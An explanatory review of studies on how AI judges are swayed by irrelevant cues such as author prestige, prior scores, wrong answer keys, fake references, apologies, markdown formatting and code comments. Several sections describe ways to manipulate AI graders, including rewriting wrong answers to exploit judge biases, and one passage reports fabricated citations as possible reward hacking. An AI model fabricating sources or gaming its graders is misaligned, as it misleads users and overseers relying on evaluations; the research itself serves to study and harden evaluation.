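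*Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) tested whether information about an author changes the scores that models give scientific abstracts. The study paired 500 abstracts with invented curricula vitae (CVs), some impressive and some not, and assigned famous researchers' names to 1,000 others. A CV can convey prestige even if the model has never heard of the author, while a famous name works only if the model already knows it. Four models, from Llama 3 8B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the abstracts on ten criteria. Author information raised some scores and lowered others, and it affected the smaller models less than the larger ones. Greater knowledge may make a model more susceptible to famous names, but the four models differ in many ways besides size, so this comparison can't establish that size is the reason.

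*Prestige over merit* (2025) was a much larger study, with 400,000 responses in which the invented authors varied in gender, ethnicity and university, plus 2,500 blind responses. The model recommended rejection more often when the university had low prestige. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, also found that AI review systems favoured prestigious institutions over unknown ones.

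But *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found no such effect in two openly available models:

| Reviewer | Blind | High-prestige authors | Low-prestige authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

The average scores are in the order a prestige bias would produce, but the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The authors' prestige also made no significant difference to whether the models caught errors in flawed manuscripts. The second result matters because a reviewer could give everyone the same average score and still check famous authors' work less carefully.

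The conflict probably has more than one cause. The studies used different models and defined prestige differently. In *Justice in Judgment* (2025), for example, authors at MIT had American names and authors at Midlands State University in Zimbabwe had Zimbabwean names. That is realistic, but any difference between the two groups could come from the university, the country or the name. A study that changes all three together may find a larger effect than one that changes only the university, but it can't show which change was responsible.

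### How people respond to the same cues

Human reviewers can be far more sensitive to a famous name than most of these models. In *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues invited some 3,300 people to review a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, a former student of his with 42. Each person saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or neither.

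The name affected how many people agreed to review the paper. According to *Pandora's Box*, which summarises the experiment, 38.5% accepted the invitation when they saw Smith's name, 30.7% when they saw no name and 28.5% when they saw Inoua's. People who agree to review a Nobel laureate's paper may differ from those who agree to review a stranger's, which could bias the rest of the experiment. The researchers therefore took people who had accepted without seeing a name and then randomly assigned them to one of the three versions.

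Among those reviewers, 23% recommended rejection when the paper carried Smith's name, 48% when it was anonymous and 65% when it carried Inoua's. The text was identical, so changing the name from Smith to Inoua accounted for the difference of 42 percentage points. However, this result comes from only one paper and one very famous man. People reviewing conference abstracts showed much less sign of bias in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*. A good university is a weaker cue than a Nobel Prize, and the same is probably true for AI judges.

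Those experiments tested only people. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed the same labelled information to people and AI judges and asked how much they trusted it. Both trusted it more when it was labelled as human-written than as AI-written. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may learn to do this when developers train them to match human preferences.

If so, the models haven't always learned it at full strength. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared how people and language models judge fallacies, and found that source information biased the people more. The two results are compatible, because judging whether an argument is fallacious gives a model something definite to check, whereas trust depends partly on who is speaking.

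### Small shifts in scores, large shifts in choices

Judges scored text higher when told that a human rather than an AI wrote it, by about 0.1 points out of 10 in Popov's experiments and by less than one point out of 100 in Germani and Spitale's. In the pairwise experiments, this preference changed up to 45 verdicts in 100. These results are compatible because the first two figures measure the change in score, while the third measures how often the verdict changed.

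Suppose that a judge's scores for two stories would differ by anything from −1 to +1 points without labels, with every difference equally likely. If one story is then labeled human and the other AI, and the human label is worth 0.12 points more (roughly Popov's figure), the labels decide the choice whenever the unlabeled scores are within 0.12 points of each other. That happens in 12% of pairs (0.24 ÷ 2), so swapping the labels would produce a verdict shift of 12 percentage points, close to the 16 that GPT-4o showed on short stories.

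The calculation doesn't fully explain the results for Gemma and Qwen. Under the same assumptions, Gemma's shift of 45 would need a label worth 0.45 points, and Qwen's shift of 74 for "educated" would need 0.74. Those judges may be more biased, or they may have judged the stories to be closer in quality. Two labels side by side may also prompt a comparison that a single label does not.

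## Does an earlier score influence the next one?

A low earlier score usually lowers the next one, even if the earlier score is a random number. AI judges often see earlier scores. In a revision loop, one model writes a draft, a judge scores it, and the writer tries again until the score is high enough. The old score may still be in the prompt when the judge reads the new draft. Several judges may also work in sequence, with each receiving the previous judge's verdict.

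Psychologists call a number that draws a later judgment towards itself an anchor, and they have studied anchoring in people since the 1970s.

### The wheel of fortune

The best-known experiment is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). They asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, and finally asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

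The anchors were 55 points apart and the median estimates 20 points apart, so the estimates moved about 36% as far as the anchors (20 ÷ 55). This ratio, called the anchoring index, is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the estimates move as far as the anchors.

People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written from 1 up to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated too little.

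Psychologists have proposed several explanations of anchoring:

- People start from the anchor and adjust their estimate, but stop too early (insufficient adjustment).
- The number comes to mind more easily afterwards, whatever it referred to (numeric priming).
- People assume that the questioner mentioned the number for a reason, so the answer is probably near it (conversational inference).
- Considering whether the anchor could be right brings to mind facts that fit it, and these facts influence the estimate (selective accessibility).
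- The anchor changes how people use the answer scale, but not what they believe about the thing they are judging (scale distortion).

The first two explanations, insufficient adjustment and priming, now look weaker. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from an anchor. Priming can't easily explain why the effect depends on whether the anchor and the estimate concern the same dimension, such as height. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) judge that the evidence favours neither selective accessibility nor scale distortion over the other.

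The same uncertainty applies to AI judges. A low earlier score might lead a judge to find more faults in an essay, or it might make a 3 seem like a normal mark without changing the judge's assessment. The new score alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

### Criminal sentences and loaded dice

Anchoring affects experts too. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested legal professionals on a fictitious case of a woman who had shoplifted for the twelfth time. In one experiment, described in Englich's *Blind or Biased?* (2006), practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read the case and then a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. Those who saw the nine-month demand gave longer sentences, even though the instructions said the number was random.

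Some participants might not have believed the instructions, so in another experiment junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by rolling dice. The researchers had loaded the dice to give the same three or nine months. Although 79% of the lawyers called the number irrelevant to their decision, those who rolled the higher number again gave longer sentences. Across this line of research, experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and felt more certain of their sentences.

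The dice experiment seems to have no published direct replication. Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions, with 8,549 participants in total. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one. The second figure is probably larger because those studies compare a high anchor with a low one, which adds together two shifts in opposite directions. The researchers also found signs of publication bias, which would make both figures too high.

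*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects from all fields, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which stays large after correcting for publication bias. But the evidence suggests that random numbers have a smaller effect as anchors, or none. There is therefore better evidence for anchoring on a prosecutor's genuine demand than on a roll of the dice.

An earlier score in a judge's prompt is more like the genuine demand, because it concerns the same piece of work, uses the same scale and appears to come from someone who has assessed it.

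### A low score from the previous round

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such scores on eight AI judges. GPT-5.2, which was not a judge, wrote 20 texts to be "competent but not exceptional", five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5 with a rubric, and a score of 4.0 or more counted as acceptance.

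Every judge scored every text under three conditions. In the blind condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. The second condition added a statement that the text was a revision. The third included that statement, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score. The researchers drew the prior score at random from 0 to 3.99, below the acceptance threshold, because a text that had passed would not come back for revision. They did not tell the judges that the score was random.

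The researchers repeated each combination 100 times at each of four temperatures (settings for how random a model's output is), which makes 192,000 calls (8 × 20 × 3 × 4 × 100). They got 185,271 usable scores. These are the changes from the blind condition to the full metadata:

| Judge | Change in score (0–5 scale) | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
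| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, although the drops for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B were tiny. The rise in Llama 3.1 8B's acceptance rate could be due to chance.

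Claude's drop is 14% of the scale and GPT-4.1's is 8%, whereas the filenames in Popov's experiments typically moved scores by 1–2%. The comparison is rough because the texts and models differed. Claude's wide interval shows that its drop varied a lot from text to text.

The change in acceptance matters more in a revision loop. Claude accepted about 22 fewer of every 100 submissions when it saw the metadata. Each of those rejections would also leave a low score for the next round, so one low score could keep a good text in the loop for longer.

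The drop could be partly due to the scale's upper limit, since a text that scores 5 when judged blind can only go down. To check this, the researchers looked at the 60 combinations of judge and text with a blind average between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points, so the upper limit can't explain the whole drop.

The effect was smallest for code review, at −0.05 points on average, compared with −0.28 for creative writing, −0.32 for summaries and −0.34 for factual answers. If judges relied on cues mainly when they had little to check, factual answers should have been among the least affected. But each kind had only five texts, and the pattern varied between judges.

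All eight models date from 2024 or 2025. The size of the effect in the strongest judges of late 2026 is unknown, and these results show no simple trend to extrapolate from. Within the Llama family, the smallest model showed a clear effect and the two larger ones almost none.

### The presence of the score and its size

If the prior score acts as an anchor, a 1.0 should pull the new score down further than a 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing text that had shown a strong effect. They ran 100 calls without metadata, 100 with the revision notice and 100 each with prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the notice and 4.36 with the full metadata.

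The researchers also looked at the probabilities GPT-4.1 gave to the first digit of its score. Without metadata, "5" had a probability of 93% and "4" had 7%. With the full metadata, "4" had essentially 100%. Adding the metadata caused this jump, but the size of the prior score in it hardly mattered, since one extra point changed the probability of a "4" by only 0.0002. The researchers call this a threshold-like pattern.

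One possible reason is that all four prior scores are below 4.0, so each indicates that the text has already failed. GPT-4.1 may have responded to the failure and not to the number, in which case the score would have worked more like the filename "failed_draft.md" than like a spin of the wheel.

The pattern is not general. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of it, and the two larger Llama models barely reacted to the metadata. GPT-4.1 itself behaved differently on a summary from another part of the study, where the size of the prior score mattered a great deal, as in ordinary anchoring. Each extra point of prior score raised the new score by 0.267, so moving from 1.0 to 3.9 raised it by about 0.77 points. On that trend, a prior score of 3.9 would give a new score of about 4.20, close to the blind average of 4.25.

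The design can't show how much of the overall drop comes from the prior score, because the full metadata also differs from the revision notice in its layout and attempt number. "Attempt: 4" alone suggests that the text has failed three times. To isolate the score's effect, the researchers would need a version with the same layout and an irrelevant number in place of the score, and they acknowledge that their study lacks one.

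They also never tested a high prior score. Seeing a 4.8 would lead a judge that anchors to give a mediocre text more points, but would not have this effect on a judge that is just harsher on revisions. Low prior scores can't distinguish the two, because both judges would give lower marks.

### A wrong label on a real message

A second experiment gives better evidence that the content of an earlier verdict matters. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 441 messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting (moving away from what is allowed) or prohibited. An older model, Llama 3 8B, had classified 219 of the messages correctly and 222 incorrectly.

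GPT-4.1 first reclassified the 222 errors. It corrected 48 (21.6%) without metadata and 51 (23.0%) when the prompt identified the task only as a revision, but only 25 (11.3%) when the metadata included the old, wrong label. The task was evidently hard, because GPT-4.1 repeated the older model's exact mistake on 146 messages even without metadata, and on 181 when the wrong label was included.

For the 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly, the researchers supplied one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random. GPT-4.1 classified 167 of these messages correctly without metadata and 150 with it. Of the 167 correct verdicts, 17 changed to the supplied wrong label.

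With the metadata, GPT-4.1's correct answers fell by 17 and its agreement with the supplied label rose by 16, so that label replaced almost all of the lost correct answers. If the metadata had merely made the model less careful, its new errors should have been spread over both wrong labels. An attempt number can't make a model favor one label this way, because it doesn't point to any.

The earlier verdicts in this experiment were always wrong, so the results measure only the harm that a wrong verdict does. The experiment did not test whether judges do better or worse overall when some of the earlier verdicts they see are right.

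### A wrong answer key

A reference answer is another kind of earlier verdict, but the judge is supposed to follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues replaced the answer keys for factual questions with wrong keys and asked 13 judges to grade by the key they were given. For each question, the judge graded one answer that matched the original key, which it should have rejected, and one that matched the wrong key, which it should have accepted.

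The table shows how often five of the judges graded in line with the key, when the wrong key was a random answer of the same type from the same dataset. SciQ contains science questions, and PopQA contains mostly "who" questions.

| Judge | SciQ, original key | SciQ, wrong key | PopQA, original key | PopQA, wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 99.2% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 98.0% | 70.9% |
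| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 99.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

A judge that ignored the wrong key and graded from its own knowledge would score 0%, and one that rejected both answers would score 50%. In most of the mistakes, judges rejected an answer that matched the key.

This is almost the opposite of anchoring, because the judges gave the supplied information too little weight. Lee and colleagues trace the problem to conflicts with the judge's stored knowledge. When they chose wrong keys that matched a judge's own mistaken answers, the judge followed them about as reliably as the original keys. The problem was also worse when the wrong key named a famous person, about whom the judge had more stored knowledge. An earlier score rarely creates this kind of conflict, since a judge has no stored knowledge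 of the score a particular essay deserves.

GPT-5 followed the wrong answer key at least 95% of the time on all four datasets in the study. That is the right behaviour if the key reflects something newer than the model's training data. But if the person who wrote the key made a mistake, GPT-5 will usually mark correct answers as wrong.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes a method in which the judge first answers the question itself, then uses its answer as the reference. This makes it better at spotting wrong answers when its own is right, but it penalises answers that may be correct when its own is wrong. Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when several solutions are valid. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) warns that judges with a reference penalise valid solutions that differ from it and favour answers that share its structure and key words.

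### Where anchoring arises inside a model

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 estimation questions. For 60 questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, as Tversky and Kahneman had done. To the other 40, they added an irrelevant statement such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." They counted a question as anchored if the number's effect on the answer was both statistically significant and large.

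Each model anchored on between 22% and 61% of the questions. The two reasoning models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-R1, had the lowest rates. On the higher-or-lower questions, the average anchoring index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama 3.2 1B, compared with about 0.4 to 0.6 in studies of people. The slot machine usually had less influence than the higher-or-lower question. GPT-4o, for example, anchored on 13% of the slot-machine questions and 37% of the others.

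Huang and colleagues used causal tracing on Llama 3.1 8B, with ten questions, to find where in the model the effect arises. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces internal values, called activations, for every token. The researchers ran a prompt normally, ran a corrupted version of it, and then restored the original activations for one token at one layer. If this brings back the original answer, the token matters at that layer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle of the model's 32 layers. The researchers conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it happens early in processing.

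That conclusion may hold only for Llama. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each with and without instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests). They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions and put a sentence about a slot machine before each one. The sentence contained a number, the anchor, which was also one of the nine answer options. The control version replaced the number in the sentence with a string of Xs of the same token length, so this comparison isolates the effect of the number, unlike the metadata experiment.

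For each prompt, they calculated

m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option)

where a logit is the raw score that a model gives an option before converting the scores into probabilities. The anchor lowered m in all four models. With low anchors, the average drop was 0.78 for the instruction-tuned Llama, which cuts the odds of the correct option against the anchor by slightly more than half (e^−0.78 ≈ 0.46). For the instruction-tuned Qwen, it was 3.69, which cuts them to about a fortieth.

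Owusu and colleagues then estimated which connections between model components produced the anchoring effect. In Llama they were mostly in the early layers, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in Qwen they were in the middle and late layers. Within each model, low and high anchors acted through almost the same layers, which suggests that the same mechanism moves answers up and down.

Neither study traced a model's internal processing while it scored a text. Llama 3.1 8B, the one model both studies traced, was also the only judge whose scores did not clearly drop in the experiment with prior scores. The pathways found in it may therefore not be the ones that lowered the scores from GPT-4.1 and Claude, whose internal activations outside researchers cannot access.

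## Do an answer's own claims and formatting change its grade?

They can, but the effect depends heavily on the cue. In tests on models from 2024 and 2025, an opening apology or headings could decide most comparisons between otherwise equal answers, while an invented reference often had no effect or counted against the answer.

References, headings and tone are part of an answer's text, unlike filenames, author names and earlier scores, and are harder to study because they often accompany real quality. A reference lets the reader check a claim, and headings make a long answer easier to follow, so a judge that prefers answers with these features may be preferring better answers. To show bias, researchers have to add a useless reference or unhelpful headings without changing the substance.

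### The 2024 catalogues

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) was an early test of fake references and visually rich formatting. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) then listed twelve biases and built an automatic test for each. In most of the tests, six judges compared two answers, first as written and then with a cue added. In the fake-reference test, a model invented a plausible source for the weaker answer. In the tone test, a model rewrote an answer in emotional language.

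To allow for random changes of verdict, the researchers also repeated the comparison without any cue. The table shows how often each judge gave the same verdict again. The two tests used different sets of answers, so each has its own baseline:

| Judge | Plain repeat | Fake reference added | Plain repeat (factual questions) | Emotional tone added (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 99.8% | 80.4% |
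| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 99.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 69.9% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 97.0% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 99.9% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 99.4% | 65.1% |

The fake reference had no visible effect on GPT-4 Turbo but changed many of ChatGPT's verdicts. Invented books and quotations had more influence than invented web addresses. Emotional tone changed about a third of the verdicts for five of the six judges, mostly against the emotional answer. Accuracy fell when the better answer was emotional and rose when the worse one was.

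Ye and colleagues tested the effect of a "refined" label by having judges score an improved answer alone and then with its revision history. Four judges gave slightly higher scores with the history and two gave lower ones, with changes between −0.29 and +0.17 points. The history included the original answer, so the judges saw more than a label.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reran these tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. An emotional tone still changed many verdicts when the better answer had it, but almost none when the worse answer did. Judges that penalized emotional writing would produce this pattern, since a penalty on the worse answer widens the gap without changing the verdict. A test that made only the worse answers emotional would have missed the bias.

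### References and revision notes

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested such cues on single answers. Seven judges scored answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10, with and without each cue. For revision notes and references, the researchers left the answer's prose exactly as it was. For tone, a model reworded it. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the unchanged answers 5.84:

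| Change to the answer | Average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Note that it had been carefully revised | 6.61 | +0.77 |
| Neutral, scholarly wording | 6.01 | +0.17 |
| Invented reference | 5.86 | +0.02 |
| Emotional wording | 5.77 | −0.07 |
| Note that no human had reviewed it | 5.27 | −0.57 |
| Marks and a note saying that its claims lacked sources | 5.05 | −0.79 |

The revision note raised scores by 0.41 points on school-level maths problems and 1.15 on graduate-level science questions. A small model can check the maths more easily, which may be why the note had less effect there. The "no human" note also called the text AI output, so part of the drop it caused may be a penalty for AI authorship.

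Emotional wording barely changed these scores, but it changed a third of the verdicts in Ye and colleagues' test. The two tests used different models and rewrites. A small change in score can also decide a close comparison, as with author labels.

Averaged over seven kinds of cue, including author labels and reviewers' opinions, the unfavourable versions lowered every judge's scores, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3 14B). The favourable versions raised scores by an average of at most 0.24 points, excluding two kinds that backfired. Figures for each kind of cue are available only for Llama.

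A note saying that nobody has checked an answer might be a fair reason to trust it less. Xu and colleagues therefore showed people 250 pairs of answers for each of four cues, including the revision notes and references, and asked whether the version with the cue was better or worse. On average, they rated the versions almost exactly "equivalent". But they saw both versions side by side and could tell the prose was identical, whereas the AI judges saw one version at a time. People who saw only the version with the note might have marked it down too.

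The anchoring studies traced Llama 3.1 8B's activations only while it answered estimation questions, but Xu and colleagues examined them while it scored answers. They compared its activations with and without a cue to find the direction in which the cue shifted them. Adding that shift when the model scored an answer without the cue lowered the score, and subtracting it when the answer had the cue brought the score back to nearly normal. Random shifts of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. The cue's trace was clearest in the later layers, whereas anchoring in the same model arose in the early ones. The experiment shows that this direction can control the score, but it doesn't rule out other ways the cue could affect it.

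The invented references did not sway Llama's grades, but that does not mean it recognised them as fake. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 language models with online search had to tell 50 valid references from 50 invalid ones. Their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The best model, at 56%, caught all the invalid references but also rejected 88% of the valid ones.

Some judges penalise answers that cite a fake source. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judges from 2023 and 2024 which of two responses was safer. The responses were identical except that one included a claim of authority and a made-up web source. Most judges leaned against the version with the source, and Command R did so strongly. The researchers used the same source whatever the topic, so judges may have found it irrelevant. Ye and colleagues' references fitted the answers, which may be why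 they were more persuasive.

Real references affect judges too, but the evidence is less direct. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons between answers to scientific questions, judged by researchers and by four open models. When an answer's sources were one standard deviation more varied, people were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, and the models were 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely. Only the people could open the sources. People were 3.5 points less likely to choose an answer with more citations in total. The study did not change the citations in otherwise identical answers, so answers with varied sources may have been better in ways that the statistical controls for length and content missed.

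A judge that counts references without checking them could also reward fabrication during training. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) found that the rate at which models fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant). A simple scoring model given only surface features of the citations scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training, so the study can't show that a preference for more citations caused the fabrication.

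### Confidence and apology

Judges also respond to how sure an answer sounds. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), most LLM judges, unlike human judges, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, even though the hedges did not affect whether the answers were correct. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two answers more assertive shifted the outcome by about 4 to 11 percentage points under an ordinary prompt. The shift was 8 to 14 points under a prompt that made the judge reason in a set structure, so more reasoning does not necessarily help.

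However, confident wording can change what an answer claims as well as its style. "The drug reduces pain" is a stronger claim than "The drug may reduce pain" and needs more evidence, so a judge may be right to treat them differently.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested how seven judges respond to edits when deciding whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed the claim itself, as human annotators confirmed. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it would mostly ignore stylistic edits. The judges then kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the stylistic edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. They were 12 points better at detecting edits that broadened a claim than edits that made it more certain.

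The second kind of edit is needed because a judge that always returned the same verdict would get a perfect score on a test of stylistic edits alone. The two weaknesses also reinforce each other, because a judge that penalises hedges and overlooks exaggerated certainty gives an answer a higher grade when the writer drops a hedge that the evidence requires.

Apologies had the largest effect in the safety experiment. AI systems often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so an apology usually accompanies a safe response. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apology to the start of responses but kept everything else, including any harmful content, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for the apologetic version (the share of verdicts calling it safer minus the share calling the other version safer) was 97 percentage points. GPT-4o's was 83 and Claude 3 Sonnet's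 was 46. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points.

The effect was smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models, which usually differ in substance. Adding apologies to all of one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 points. A friendly offer of further help at the end changed it by at most 2 points.

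Judges that agreed more with human raters were not reliably more resistant to these cues. If most of the safe responses in a test set contain apologies, a judge can score well by looking for apologies, but it will then mark a harmful response as safe if the response begins with one.

### Headings and bullet points

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a set of simple symbols for headings, bold text and lists. Five judges could choose either version or call a tie, and Soumik showed the pairs in both orders. A separate test compared answers with longer versions that added elaboration but no new facts. A score of +1 means that the judge always chose the markdown or longer version, and −1 that it always chose the other:

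| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown might make an answer easier to read, but two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the Markdown version only 57% of the time on average, compared with 73–97% for every AI judge except GPT-4o. Two people are too few to show how much readers in general like formatting, though the gap is wide for most of the judges.

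These scores also depend on the test. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), the measured preference for answers with a bullet in front varied with their length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested, far below most of Soumik's figures. It measured length bias differently from Soumik, so a judge that scores low on one test may not ignore padding in another.

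Comparing judges with human votes doesn't settle the question either. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor given only the surface form of answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used test set. We can't tell from the votes alone whether people voted for the form or the better answers also had better form.

### An automatic search for biases

All these experiments began with a researcher's guess about what might sway a judge. BiasScope, the method developed by Lai and colleagues, searches for biases automatically. It starts with seven known biases and uses a stronger "teacher" model to test a target judge:

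1. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each pair to appeal to a known bias, while trying to keep it wrong.
2. The judge compares the pairs and explains its choices. When it chooses the wrong answer, it has to explain its reasoning further.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases they suggest and merges duplicates.
4. For each new bias, the teacher rewrites the worse answers in a separate test set, JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. If the judge makes more errors than before, the bias joins the list and the cycle repeats, up to four times.

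The researchers ran BiasScope on seven small open models and found between 14 and 48 biases in each. Some concern presentation, while others are broader, such as a preference for novel information. The rewrites raised the average error rate on JudgeBench from 42.5% to 49.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Maths had the largest increase, 11.1 points.

This increase probably overstates the biases' effect. BiasScope keeps a bias if the error rate rises by any amount, so some biases with no real effect will pass by chance, and the reported average comes from the same test set used to select them.

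The rewrites also made the answers longer, which may explain much of their effect. On a different test set, the rewrites raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate fell to 27.9% when the researchers cut the rewritten answers to their original length. Mistral 7B's rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7%, then fell to 36.1% after the same cut. Cutting therefore removed about nine-tenths of the increase. Lai and colleagues point out that some of it remained, so length can't be the whole explanation. Cutting can also remove an answer's conclusion, so the exact share due to length is uncertain.

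The researchers also used the method to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro. They generated 6,200 rewritten pairs, kept those that fooled the model Qwen3 32B whichever answer came first, and removed faulty items by hand, which left 1,178. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of them, and Doubao-Seed-1.6, the best of five judges, in 20.4%. Because every pair had already fooled one capable model, these figures compare judges on hard cases and don't measure how often they fail in ordinary use.

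## Do comments in code change what AI reviewers find?

Comments in code can change what AI reviewers find, but the evidence conflicts. In tests on models from 2024 and early 2025, a single comment often changed the verdict on whether a program was correct. In a later study, eight models looked for security flaws in short programs, and misleading comments made no measurable difference on average. Recent models did change their verdicts when the cue was in the text around the code, such as a note about its author or an earlier check.

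### Why code is a good test

Comments in code are notes for human readers, and the computer ignores them when it runs the program. Renaming a variable everywhere it appears doesn't affect the result either. Researchers can therefore change comments and variable names and be certain that the program still does the same thing. They can also run the program on test cases to find out whether it works, so they know which verdict is right, whereas Popov had no known right verdict on the quality of an essay.

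Test cases can miss faults, however. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) examined a published collection of correct and faulty programs and found that the testing code for one part never ran its checks. Farrag then found defects in 79 programs that had already passed an audit of their labels.

Comments and names also help a reader understand what a program is for. In an example from *When Names Disappear* (2025), a model summarised a program's purpose when it saw the original names, but only described the code line by line after the researchers scrambled them. A judge can therefore reasonably use comments, but it makes a mistake if it follows a comment that contradicts the code.

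### Comments about correctness and purpose

For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 programs that people had submitted to programming contests. In each of five languages, they took one correct and one wrong solution to each of 200 problems. They removed all comments and then added one of six cues. Four were comments, which declared the code correct, called the author an expert, called the author a beginner, or misdescribed the task. The fifth cue replaced variable names with random 24-letter strings, and the sixth added an unused function.

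Six judges read the task and the program, reasoned step by step and decided whether the program was correct. They had no reference solution. These are the results for four of them on the Python programs:

| Judge | Cue | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| | Declared correct | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| | Task misdescribed | 60.5% | 82.5% |
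| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | 79.7% | 63.5% |
| | Declared correct | 88.1% | 51.8% |
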